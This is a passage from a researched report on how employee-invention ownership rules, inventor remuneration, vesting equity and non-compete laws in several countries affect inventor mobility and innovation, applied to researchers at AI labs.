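### Whether the American studies conflict

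Patents rose by 14% when employees gained rights, yet Armstrong and colleagues found benefits when employers gained them. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the number of patents in a state, while the second concerns who changed jobs and the characteristics of the average patent. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the ruling raised the number of patents.

Wu and colleagues counted patents after the Texas ruling, using more than 1.5 million applications filed between 1992 and 2011. Company-owned information technology patents fell by 24% in states without protective laws, relative to states with them. This fits the earlier finding that patenting rose when employees gained rights. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because finer comparisons gave smaller drops, about 6% when the researchers compared similar counties and 2% when they followed individual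 inventors.

The patents that companies filed after the ruling received more citations on average. The inventors may have done better work, but the average would also rise if companies stopped filing weak patents. Suppose a company has ten inventions a year and stops patenting the three least promising. Its average rises even though the other seven are no better. The same effect could explain part of the rise in breadth and spread, which are also averages per patent.

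The two studies of the ruling measured different things, so their findings about what inventors worked on afterwards could both be right. Wu and colleagues counted fields of technology and found that inventors were less likely to patent in fields that were new to them. Armstrong and colleagues counted the owners of the patents that inventions cited and found that inventions drew on a wider range of sources. An inventor who concentrates on data compression could easily cite patents from more companies than before.

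The two studies also date the change differently. Wu and colleagues start from the district court's 2002 decision, so their "after" period includes the years that Armstrong and colleagues use as "before". If inventors reacted to that decision, Armstrong and colleagues' comparison would tend to understate the effect, but Armstrong and colleagues looked for early reactions and found little sign of them.

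Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, and none of these studies can fully correct for that. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Jinyoung Kim and Gerald Marschke, who found that companies patent more and rely less on secrecy when they risk losing employees. A law that strengthens employees' position could therefore raise the number of patents without producing any new inventions, and a ruling that strengthens employers' position could lower it because companies feel safer keeping secrets. This explanation fits the established companies better than the new ones, which had no earlier habit of secrecy.

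The evidence that employee rights encourage some extra invention is therefore reasonable but not strong. Armstrong and colleagues provide weaker evidence that employer rights keep people in their jobs.

### University inventions in Norway and Germany

The American changes affected how much an employer could take from an inventor by contract. Norway and Germany went further and changed the ownership rule for a whole profession.

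University researchers in Norway used to own their inventions outright, under a rule called the professor's privilege. Norway ended the privilege in 2003 and gave universities the majority of the rights, as American universities usually have. Hvide and Jones (2018) studied the effect using comprehensive data on Norwegian workers, companies and patents. After the reform, university researchers started companies and patented inventions at half the previous rate. The quality of the start-ups and patents also declined, so the reform did not discourage only the weakest projects.

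Until 2002, Germany exempted professors from its Employee Inventions Act. After the exemption ended, the act's usual steps for reporting and claiming an invention applied to them, and a university that earned money from a claimed invention had to pay the inventor at least 30% of the revenue. *Knowledge Creates Markets* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,946 university inventors with 4,551 inventors at public research institutes, such as those of the Max Planck Society, using data from 1995 to 2008. The reform did not affect the institutes because they had always owned their researchers' inventions.

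Patents on university inventions fell by about 14% relative to the institutes, after adjusting for each researcher's usual output, publications and general trends. The raw drop was much larger, from about 756 patents a year to 397, while the institutes' total fell only from 1,230 to 1,132, so the estimate depends heavily on those adjustments. It still shows a decline, as in Norway.

Patent ownership changed greatly, which the overall figure does not show. Before the reform, most professors handed their inventions to companies they worked with, and companies owned 74% of the patents on university inventions. Company-owned patents then fell by about 53%. University-owned patents rose nearly sixfold, but from too small a base to make up the loss. Companies that had dealt directly with professors now had to negotiate with university offices that were often new to the work. Czarnitzki and colleagues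 conclude that the reform probably reduced the transfer of technology to industry, though they did not measure licences or research contracts.

They found no measurable effect on start-ups. University researchers founded about 43 companies a year after the reform, down from 46, and the institutes' researchers also founded slightly fewer. The estimate is imprecise and, by a standard calculation, compatible with anything from a fall of about 31% to a rise of about 36%. That range still makes a fall as large as Norway's unlikely.

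The German reform came with €46.2 million for new agencies to help universities sell inventions, which may have offset some of the harm. The starting points may also have differed. A German professor who had already given her patent to a company could not easily build a start-up on it, so losing the right to own it made little difference to her chances of starting a company. Before the reform, each extra patent that a researcher owned personally was associated with about 34% more start-ups, while company-owned patents showed no such link. Part of the link for personally owned patents must come from researchers who kept their patents because they planned to start a company.

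Comparisons between universities also support ownership by the researcher, but they are weaker evidence because no rule changed. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite two. In the first, Swedish academics, who own their inventions, were twice as likely as American academics to become entrepreneurs. In both countries, academics who founded a company earned less on average afterwards. In the second, Kenney and Patton compared six North American universities. The University of Waterloo in Canada, the only one that let inventors keep ownership, produced as many technology spin-offs as the University of Wisconsin–Madison and more than the others, with fewer academics and less research support.

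### How much applies to AI labs

The American studies concern ideas like the researcher's weekend method for shrinking language models. Her training method is part of her job, so a lab with a well-drafted contract would own it in every state, before and after the Texas ruling. Even the weekend method might belong to the lab under California law. The rule changes in these studies therefore affect a smaller share of an AI researcher's work than of an engineer's at a company with a narrow product line.

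Many American AI researchers also live in a state that the studies count as protected, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. The law firm Ogletree Deakins counts eleven states with such laws, including New Jersey and New York, which have joined since the period that the studies cover. Economists could run a more relevant test by comparing AI staff in New York with colleagues at the same companies in an unprotected state such as Massachusetts, before and after New York's law changed in 2023. They would need employment records rather than patents to see who moved.

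Existing estimates of job changes miss many AI researchers because they rely on patents. An inventor counts as having moved only if she later files a patent for another company. A researcher who moves between two labs that keep their training methods secret may never appear in the data. Armstrong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to unpatented innovations, though they think the theory behind them should. It is plausible that the theory applies to job changes, since an employer can threaten to sue over a secret as well as a patent, but less plausible that it applies to disclosure.

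The university reforms are more relevant in one way, because they changed the rule for a researcher's main work. But a university usually cannot use an invention itself and has to find a company that will. Much of the damage in Germany seems to have come from putting an office between the professor and that company. An AI lab supplies the computers and can use a new training method as soon as someone discovers it. Employer ownership should therefore harm a lab less than it harmed Norwegian universities, as the theory predicts for work that depends heavily on the employer's money. The reforms are a better guide to what happens when AI academics work with companies or start their own.

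The Norwegian result still matters for ideas that a lab did not ask for. University researchers choose their own topics, and they patented much less once they held only a minority of the rights. A lab researcher with an unexpected idea faces a similar choice, although her career and salary give her reasons to pursue it that a patent share did not give a professor. Weaker incentives may also explain why innovation fell in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu found no support for the explanation that innovation fell because inventors moved less and so combined fewer ideas.

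Stronger employer ownership rights can also slow the spread of knowledge through job moves while widening it through patents. In the Texas study, they were associated with fewer job changes, so fewer people took what they knew to other companies, but also with patents that a wider range of companies cited. For a chipmaker that patents heavily, the wider spread through patents might make up for the loss from fewer job moves. An AI lab that patents little of its core work would see mainly the loss, because its methods would reach rivals only if someone left, published them or worked them out independently.

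German professors could publish an invention two months after reporting it to the university, so papers could still give companies some of what they no longer received through patents. A researcher at an AI lab, by contrast, normally needs her employer's permission to publish.

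## Whether paying inventors keeps them

In the Texas study, inventors changed jobs less often where employers had stronger rights over their ideas. An employee-vesting rule might instead keep inventors by paying them. When a German or Japanese lab takes over a researcher's invention, it owes her inventor remuneration, which is the main thing the rule leaves her. If she expects a fair share of what her method earns, a rival's offer may tempt her less. But this can only work if the payment is large enough to matter beside her salary, she knows about it, and she would lose something by resigning.

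### How the payment is calculated

A German employer calculates an inventor's payment by multiplying the value of the invention by the employee's share in it. Harhoff and Hoisl (2006), in *Institutionalized Incentives for Ingenuity*, describe three ways to find the value. The employer can estimate the licence fee it would pay an outsider for a comparable invention, calculate what the invention earns after costs, or estimate what an independent inventor would have charged for it.

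The employee's share depends on how much the employer contributed. Under guidelines the Labour Ministry issued in 1959, an employee gets 1 to 6 points for how independently she found the problem, 1 to 6 for how little she relied on the company's knowledge and equipment to solve it, and 1 to 8 for her position, with the most points for the most junior staff. Three points give her 2% of the value, and the maximum of 20 gives her all of it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Arbitration Board and the courts use them to check payments.

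Suppose the researcher's training method saves a German lab €30 million in computing costs, and the lab would have paid an outsider a tenth of that, €3 million, for a licence. The lab had asked her to make training cheaper but had not told her how, which earns her 2 points. She gets 1 point for the solution because she relied on her professional training, the lab's earlier experiments and its computers. Under the guidelines, she gets 2 more for leading a research group. Her 5 points entitle her to 7% of the €3 million, or €210,000. If a colleague contributed half of the idea, they get €105,000 each.

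A technician who noticed the problem unprompted and solved it with less help might score 12 points and receive 32%, or €960,000. The formula pays least to people whose job is to invent, the same people an AI lab most fears losing.

Other countries leave more to companies or judges.

| Country | How the amount is set |
|---|---|
| Japan | Company rules or a contract, after the employer has consulted staff. A court decides if there are no rules or if applying them would be unreasonable. |
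| China | Contract or company rules. Without them, at least 4,000 yuan for a granted patent, plus a share of earnings, such as at least 5% of operating profit from the invention for three to five years. |
| France | Collective agreements, company agreements or contracts. The statute requires extra pay but gives no formula. |
| United Kingdom | The patent office or a court awards a fair share, but only if the invention or its patent has brought the employer an outstanding benefit. |

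The fixed Chinese sum is tiny compared with pay in AI research. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, some doctoral interns at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

### What German inventors received

Harhoff and Hoisl surveyed inventors in Germany whose European patents dated from 1993 to 1997, and about 3,350 replied. Among the 1,983 whose answers were complete enough to analyse, the average payment was 1.8% of a year's gross salary for the patent they were asked about and about 8% for all their patents together. Most people received much less than these averages. About 78% had received 1% of their salary or less for the patent, while 18 people had received more than a year's salary for all their patents.

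The payments followed the law closely. Patents worth more than €10 million brought each inventor 4.0% of salary on average, compared with 0.7% for patents worth less than €30,000. Inventors with doctorates averaged 1.4%, while those with only secondary schooling or vocational training averaged 3.4%, as expected under the points system.

About 60% of the inventors who gave an opinion said the law motivated them, and 28% said it demotivated them. The demotivated group complained mainly that payments were too small or late, or that they could not see how the employer had calculated them. A few described quarrels with colleagues. About 2% of the demotivated group said inventors obstructed newer inventions that would replace the ones they were earning from. Only a handful of people reported this, but it would do more harm in an AI lab, where a better training method may replace the current one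 within months.

### What happened when Japan raised the payments

Many Japanese inventors did not know how their employers rewarded inventions. Onishi and Owan (2010), in *Incentive Pay or Windfalls*, matched a survey of companies with a survey of their inventors. Of 508 inventors whose employers reported paying them according to an invention's revenue, 206, or about 40%, said that no such scheme existed. Some may have misremembered, because the questions concerned work they had done years earlier. But in a 2002 survey, only about 17% of companies' patent managers thought that most employees knew the main features of the scheme. Many managers also feared that large payments would cause resentment among staff outside research, which gave them a reason not to publicize the schemes.

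Onishi and Owan found no clear effect on the number, value or commercial use of patents after adjusting for the possibility that inventors with commercially successful patents take more interest in the rules. This is not surprising, since an unexpected payment can't influence an inventor's work, or her decision to stay, until it arrives.

Japanese courts then stopped companies from deciding on their own what payment to an inventor was reasonable. Managing IP's *Inventors rise up to claim their rights* describes an Olympus employee who had received ¥210,000 for an invention used in reading CDs. Olympus earned about ¥13 billion from licensing a group of patents that included it. He claimed he was owed about ¥200 million. In 2001 the Tokyo High Court awarded him only about ¥2.3 million more, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2003. Lawsuits by inventors rose from an average of 0.6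 a year in the 1990s to 5.4 a year between 2001 and 2005, and many companies raised their payments to avoid being sued.

Onishi, Owan and Nagaoka (2021), in *How Do Inventors Respond to Financial Incentives?*, used the rulings as a natural experiment, since the companies had acted because they feared lawsuits, not because they expected better research. Only industries with a high risk of lawsuits introduced payments tied to commercial success or greatly strengthened them. In those industries, the stronger incentives reduced the number of highly cited patents and of patents that drew on science.

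This is probably because such payments make risky projects less attractive. Suppose a researcher can choose between a project certain to earn 8 and one with a 10% chance of earning 100. The second earns 10 on average, and on a fixed salary she risks little by trying it. If part of her income depends on the result, she may prefer the first.

*Monetary Incentives for Corporate Inventors* (Onishi, Owan and Nagaoka, 2015), an earlier version of the research, followed 830 inventors at 155 large companies from 2000 to 2005. When an employer raised the ceiling on payments, its inventors' patents cited fewer scientific papers, which the researchers took as a sign of less exploratory work. Those patents received slightly more citations on average. This can be consistent with the 2021 result, because an average can rise even while the best patents become rarer.

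The shift away from science was strongest in chemicals and drugs and did not appear in computing, electronics and mechanical engineering. AI is a computing field, but the search for a new training method can use a great deal of computing power and find nothing, so its risks look more like those of drug research. Onishi and Owan also warn that inventors may neglect work that earns them no such payments, such as safety testing. A lab that paid its researchers for profitable methods would give them less reason to spend time testing for risks.

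Investors seem to have welcomed the changes. Yamazaki and Inouye (2008) found in *Event Studies Concerning the Effects of the Thirty-Fifth Article* that the court rulings and new pay schemes increased the value of companies. This is evidence of what investors expected, but later research on patents is a better guide to what inventors did.

None of these studies measured whether the payments kept inventors from leaving. Harhoff and Hoisl asked about job changes, and 83% of their inventors had not changed employer since making the invention, but they used the answers only to adjust their estimates of patent value and pay. Onishi and colleagues left out inventors who had changed companies, because the better-paying firms might have attracted the better inventors. This helped them measure effort, but it meant they could not measure departures. Onishi and Owan suggest, without testing the idea,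 that American companies may need generous invention pay to keep their best researchers, whereas few Japanese scientists changed employers.

### Nakamura and Shanks

The two best-known claims for inventor remuneration came from people who had already left.

Shuji Nakamura developed bright blue light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at the Japanese company Nichia in the early 1990s and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Nichia paid him ¥20,000, or less than $200, for the main patent he later sued over. At the end of 1999 he left for a professorship at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nichia sued him in the United States over trade secrets, and in 2001 he sued Nichia in Tokyo for his share of the profits.

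In 2004 the Tokyo District Court put Nichia's profit from the patent at about ¥120 billion and Nakamura's contribution at half. Those figures implied a payment of ¥60 billion, but the court awarded him ¥20 billion, which was all he had asked for. Nichia appealed, and in 2005 the two sides settled for about ¥840 million, then worth $8 million. The High Court had proposed a settlement covering all his inventions at the company, based on a profit of about ¥12 billion and a contribution of 5%. That came to about ¥600 million before interest, a hundredth of what the first court's figures implied. A researcher deciding whether to stay could hardly predict what such a claim would be worth.

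Japanese law had entitled Nakamura to reasonable remuneration throughout his time at Nichia, and he still left. An early and generous payment might have changed his mind, but the professorship he left for also offered him more freedom.

Ian Shanks invented a device for testing blood and other fluids while working for Unilever in Britain in 1982. He built the first version at home, but the invention belonged to Unilever under section 39. The technology later became important in glucose tests for people with diabetes, and Unilever eventually earned about £24 million from the patents, mostly by licensing them. Shanks left in 1986 and applied for compensation in 2006.

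The patent office and two courts rejected his claim, partly because £24 million was not much for a company of Unilever's size. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It compared the patents with others from the research subsidiary that employed him, not with the whole group's profits, and awarded him 5% of the £24 million, which came to £2 million after adjusting for inflation. This approach should help a researcher at Google DeepMind in London, whose lab belongs to a much larger company, but only if the lab patents her invention.

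Harhoff and Hoisl found that inventors avoid disputes over payment because they fear for their careers. Inventors who have resigned have less to fear from a former employer. A legal right to payment may therefore be easier to use after leaving, which makes it a poor reason to stay.

### Pay and shares at AI labs

AI labs now pay far more than most of these awards. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports a monthly cost of over $100,000 per employee, or more than $1.2 million a year. This is an average over all staff, not only researchers.

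In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers as much as $100 million to join. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. A tenth of $100 million would still be more than Nakamura received for all his work at Nichia.

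Less famous researchers can also gain more by moving than by waiting for inventor remuneration. The researcher in the German example would receive €210,000 for her method. A rival that raised her salary from €1 million to €1.5 million would give her more than twice that amount in extra pay every year. 华尔街见闻 describes a Chinese researcher whose pay rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he changed companies.

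These offers partly reflect what a researcher's knowledge is worth to a rival. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay to avoid losses, such as a failed training run or a needed expert leaving for a competitor. Competition between labs therefore gives researchers some of the value of their ideas, even where no statute requires it.

Much of this pay comes as shares, which, unlike inventor remuneration, can make leaving expensive. Companies typically grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over about four years. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest, although OpenAI once threatened in its exit documents to take away even vested shares if a leaver refused to promise silence.

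Suppose the researcher joins a lab with a grant of $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the share price triples in the first two. If she then resigns, she loses unvested shares worth $6 million, but she would still be owed her German compensation for her inventions after moving to a rival. Vesting shares are therefore a much more likely reason for a researcher to stay.

Even so, a rival can offer to replace what she would lose. It may also promise shares that she expects to rise faster, as some departing Google DeepMind staff told Nolan. OpenAI has reduced what its own new staff lose by leaving early. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped requiring them to work for six months before any shares vested, so that they could take risks without fear of being dismissed before they had any shares.

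Equity may also do less to keep people once they can sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out $14 billion (Wilson, *AI liquidity*, 2026), and in November 2026 Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Someone who is already rich may care less about the next instalment than about the work. But a lab that gives its staff no chance to sell may lose them to one that pays more cash. 宁明亮Seerning points out that options in a private company turn into money only when an outsider buys, and that ordinary employees may get nothing if a larger company hires the leaders without buying the firm.

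High pay has not prevented departures. 宁明亮Seerning reports a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, lost four co-founders within a year, although co-founders usually hold more shares than other staff. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more people were joining for the money and not for the company's mission. People who join for money are presumably more easily hired away by an offer of higher pay.

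Anthropic's researchers have a median tenure of only 0.8 years, but this is weak evidence that they leave quickly. By the same count, the company's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so at least 60% of them must have joined during that year. A better test of whether shares keep people would be whether resignations rise just after a large instalment vests.

Statutory pay could still matter to a junior researcher at a smaller company, where €210,000 might be several years' salary. At a leading AI lab, a payment of that size would rarely decide whether someone stays.

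A lab can combine the two kinds of pay in some countries. China's Patent Law encourages employers to reward inventors with shares, options or dividends. Since a reform took effect in 2016, Japanese employers can provide a "reasonable benefit" in forms other than cash, including stock options. Nagaoka, Owan and Onishi expected the reform to give companies more freedom to design rewards (*Incentive Design for Inventors*, 2014). Japanese government guidelines require the benefit to be a reward for the invention, so shares that a lab gives every recruit would not count. The lab could grant extra shares for a particular method and let them vest over four years, which would give the inventor a reason to stay. But if she resigned and lost them, she might argue that the benefit had not been reasonable.

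## Studies of non-compete and confidentiality clauses

Shares that vest over several years give a researcher a reason to stay, while a non-compete clause can keep her away from rivals however much they offer. Countries differ both in who first owns an invention and in how they treat non-competes and NDAs, so a simple comparison of countries can make the effects of a non-compete law look like those of an ownership rule.

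### Rules that vary together

If researchers in California changed labs twice as often as researchers in London, ownership rules might explain the gap, because inventions first belong to the inventor in California but to the employer in the UK. But the gap might also arise because California refuses to enforce non-competes, while British courts enforce reasonable ones. Comparing only these two places cannot show which difference is responsible.

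American states offer more combinations of ownership rules and non-compete law. California, Minnesota and Washington limit employers' claims to inventions employees make in their own time and ban non-competes, while Texas does neither. Illinois limits those claims but lets employers use non-competes for well-paid staff. North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-competes but have no law on employees' inventions. A study covering all these states could in principle separate the effects of the two kinds of law, but hardly any AI researchers work in North Dakota or Oklahoma. The better evidence comes from places where non-compete law changed and the ownership rule stayed the same.

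### Non-compete law in late 2026

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to exempt narrow restraints. Since 2024 California law has also covered clauses that employees signed in other states, and employees can sue companies that use them. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a lab that buys a start-up can still hold its founder to a non-compete clause.

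The United States has no general federal law on non-competes. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. It still challenges particular clauses as unfair competition. Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen (2026), in the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, report that Minnesota banned non-competes in 2023 and that a ban took effect in Washington state, home of Microsoft and Amazon, on 30 June 2026. Eleven other states ban them only for workers below a certain level of pay or seniority, which does little for most AI researchers.

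British courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. No statute governs these clauses, and an employer doesn't have to pay a former employee while one applies. The law firm Macfarlanes cites estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months.

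The UK government has promised to change this but has not said how. In 2023 a Conservative government announced a three-month cap but never enacted it (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The Department for Business and Trade's *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) set out options ranging from a limit on length to a complete ban. One option was a ban below a salary threshold, which might be £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), preferred this kind of ban, with a time limit for people who earn more. Most researchers at a leading lab would earn more than the threshold, so only the time limit would apply to them.

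AI start-ups then pressed for more in an open letter that Inherent Labs, founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published in September 2026. The letter, signed by 20 founders, opposed non-competes, long notice periods and enforced leave, according to Сизов (2026) in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. On 9 October Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation on non-competes. Crane (2026) points out in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the announcement gave no detail of how the law would work, although some headlines called it a ban. Finance and consulting lobby groups asked for reform rather than abolition, Ingham (2026) reports in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. The autumn Budget brought little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

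Under the German Commercial Code, a non-compete can last at most two years, and the employer must pay at least half of the employee's previous contractual pay throughout. A clause that promises no pay is void. If a clause promises too little, the employee can either comply and collect the money or ignore the clause. For a researcher on €1 million, a one-year restraint would cost the lab at least €500,000, more than twice the €210,000 it owed her for the training method in the earlier example. But the Federal Labour Court held in 2022 that shares granted by a parent company normally don't count towards this minimum. A German subsidiary of an American lab could therefore hold someone paid mostly in the parent's shares to a non-compete for much less than half of what she earned.

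France also requires employers to pay employees for a non-compete clause, under a rule its highest civil court laid down in 2002. The clause must protect a legitimate interest, be limited in time and area, and take account of the employee's particular job. Collective agreements often set the amount.

China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last up to two years, and the employer must pay monthly compensation. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, the Supreme People's Court lets an employee who has complied claim 30% of her average monthly pay, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. The one-year rule on inventions applies separately and requires neither a contract clause nor payment.

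| Place | First owner of an invention made in the job | Non-compete after leaving | Pay during the restraint | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employee, until an assignment takes effect | Void | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| United Kingdom | Employer | Valid if reasonable | Not required | No fixed limit |
| Germany | Employee, then usually the employer | Valid if paid and justified | At least half of contractual pay | Two years |
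| France | Employer | Valid if paid and justified | Required | No general statutory limit |
| China | Employer | Valid for senior and confidential staff | Required | Two years |

Germany and California both make the employee the first owner of an invention, but a German lab can pay a departing researcher not to work for competitors for up to two years, while a Californian lab can't enforce a non-compete against her. A study that grouped them by ownership rule would average results from places with very different non-compete rules.

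### Paid leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of an AI lab using these restraints. Its London staff have both non-compete and garden leave clauses in their contracts. A non-compete applies after the job ends. During garden leave, an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work and cannot start another job until her notice runs out.

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes non-compete periods of several months for people on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of models, and a full year of paid leave for some senior researchers. Google defended the terms as standard. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, publicly urged people not to sign these contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*.

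A DeepMind researcher who receives her full salary during a year-long non-compete can still lose the job she was leaving for. In Xataka On's *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality*, a former employee says that AI start-ups will not wait six months to a year for a new hire. Large rivals can wait more easily, so the non-compete probably steers people towards other big labs or keeps them where they are. The delay also helps DeepMind, because a method that is new when a researcher resigns may be common knowledge by the time she can use it.

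OpenAI and Anthropic can't enforce non-competes against their staff in California. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop using them for most of its American employees, years before Washington's ban.

DeepMind has lost people despite the restraints. Nolan's figures show its hires falling steeply relative to its departures while these clauses were in use. In June 2026 two of Google's best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). But Nolan's figures do not separate London from California, where Google also has many AI researchers, and nobody knows how many more people would have left without the clauses.

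Banning non-competes might change less in London than the start-ups hope. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argues that employers would use garden leave more. A lab that already pays senior staff not to work for a year could write the whole year into the notice clause, which is why the start-ups' letter also criticised long notice periods. The government has said it will look at notice periods too.

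### Silicon Valley and section 16600

The idea that non-compete law shapes whole industries owes much to the legal scholar Ronald Gilson. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), he compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's greater success to its culture of open networks and frequent job changes. Gilson argued that the law made this culture possible. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with their employers or leave their field. Californian employers could not enforce them, so knowledge spread as people changed jobs.

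Each company would like to stop its own engineers from leaving while hiring freely from the others. If all companies can enforce non-competes, they all do, and each loses access to what the others know. California's Section 16600 prevents this by making non-competes unenforceable for every company. Gilson thought this effect was accidental, since the state adopted the rule a century before it had a computer industry.

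Researchers replying to Gilson have disputed how much of the difference the law explains. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that people in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Turnover was about as high in the state's other computer clusters, which favours Gilson's legal explanation over one based on a culture peculiar to Silicon Valley. Outside computing, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The statute covers every trade, so it can't produce the pattern by itself. It may matter only in industries, such as AI, where a new employer gains a lot from what a recruit knows.

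Barnett and Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*, go further and attribute the two regions' fortunes mainly to technology and economics. Route 128's largest companies made minicomputers, a market that personal computers largely destroyed in the 1980s. This objection is hard to answer because there are only two regions to compare.

Californian employers have other ways to discourage people from leaving. *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave* (Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal, 2013) found that when a US semiconductor company sued more often over patents, fewer of its inventors left to join or start rivals. The study compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not explain the result.

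Their model can be applied to the numbers from the earlier hold-up example, in which the idea is worth 10 to the lab and 7 to the researcher if she takes it to a rival. The lab owns the idea, and her departure would cost it half the idea's value, or 5. If the lab never sues, she needs an extra 7 to stay and the lab will offer at most 5, so she leaves. If there is a 30% chance that the lab would sue, win back its full loss and spend 2 on lawyers, leaving is worth only 4 to her (7 minus 30% of 10). The lab expects to lose 4.1 if she goes (70% of 5 plus 30% of 2), so it pays her 4 and she stays. But if the idea were worth 20 to her elsewhere, she would leave despite the risk of a lawsuit. This matches the finding in the paper's title, that inventors with the best outside prospects were relatively unaffected.

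In this model ownership and restraint work together, because the lab can threaten to sue only if it owns something it can sue over. AI labs would mostly have to rely on trade secret claims, which don't depend on the ownership rule for patentable inventions.

### When states changed their non-compete laws

Michigan provides the cleanest test of the effect of non-competes alone. The state had refused to enforce them since 1905. In 1985 the legislature replaced a set of old competition statutes and, apparently by accident, repealed the ban along with them. Employers could then enforce non-competes, while the rules on who owned employees' inventions did not change.

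In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors in Michigan, which had begun to allow enforcement of non-competes, and in states that continued to refuse it. After the change, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to switch employers, relative to the others. The fall was larger among inventors whose skills were specific to their company and those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many AI researchers fit both descriptions, though skills in training large models are valuable at every leading lab, not just one.

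An accidental repeal is useful to study because it was not a response to a trend in job changes. But this one covers a single state whose economy depended on car makers, which were having a difficult decade. Marx and colleagues adjusted for changes in the car industry, but like the Texas study, theirs misses people who moved and patented nothing afterwards. It has the before-and-after comparison that the Texas estimate of job changes lacked, so its 8% is more trustworthy than the Texas figure of 16%.

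Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei's *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023) examines how every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014 affected invention. An average-sized change that made the clauses easier to enforce reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Job changes and new companies in innovative industries also became rarer. Publicly traded companies invested more when they could hold on to their staff, as supporters of non-competes predict, but the extra investment produced few additional inventions.

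As with the Texas ruling, part of the fall in patents could be because companies kept more inventions secret. Johnson and colleagues checked whether the lost patents were trivial and concluded that the decline was a real loss of innovation. That check does not fully rule out secrecy as an explanation, because companies could also keep their best inventions secret.

Some evidence is more favorable to non-competes. Andrews and colleagues cite work by Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, which found that wages grew faster for highly educated workers who signed a non-compete, perhaps because employers invested more in them. Wages grew more slowly for less educated workers who signed one.

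### A randomised trial

Companies choose who gets a non-compete, so people who have one differ from people who don't. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) avoided this problem in *Clause and Effect* by assigning the clauses at random. According to Andrews and colleagues, the trial covered about 14,000 job offers to short-term contractors in finance and varied whether the offer contained a non-compete, how long the restraint lasted and how prominently the contract displayed it.

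The non-compete clause reduced later work for competing firms by 57%, even though many people did not read it when it appeared deep in the contract. People who signed earned 4% to 8% less, whether or not a court was likely to uphold the clause. Adding a non-compete to an NDA did not further reduce how much sensitive information contractors passed on.

If that last result holds for AI labs, non-competes harm researchers considerably and protect little that an NDA doesn't. But a contractor in finance can leak a client list, which is easy to recognise as confidential. A researcher can bring know-how to a rival, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, without disclosing a document, and the trial was not designed to detect this. A researcher with a multimillion-dollar offer would also be more likely than a contractor on a short job to hire a lawyer to read the clause.

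Clauses that no court would enforce still affect workers, which complicates comparisons of national laws. In the OECD surveys, workers whose clauses were probably unenforceable were more likely to say they would turn down a job that breached them than workers whose clauses were probably valid. Mexico bans non-competes, but employers there still use them.

### The OECD surveys

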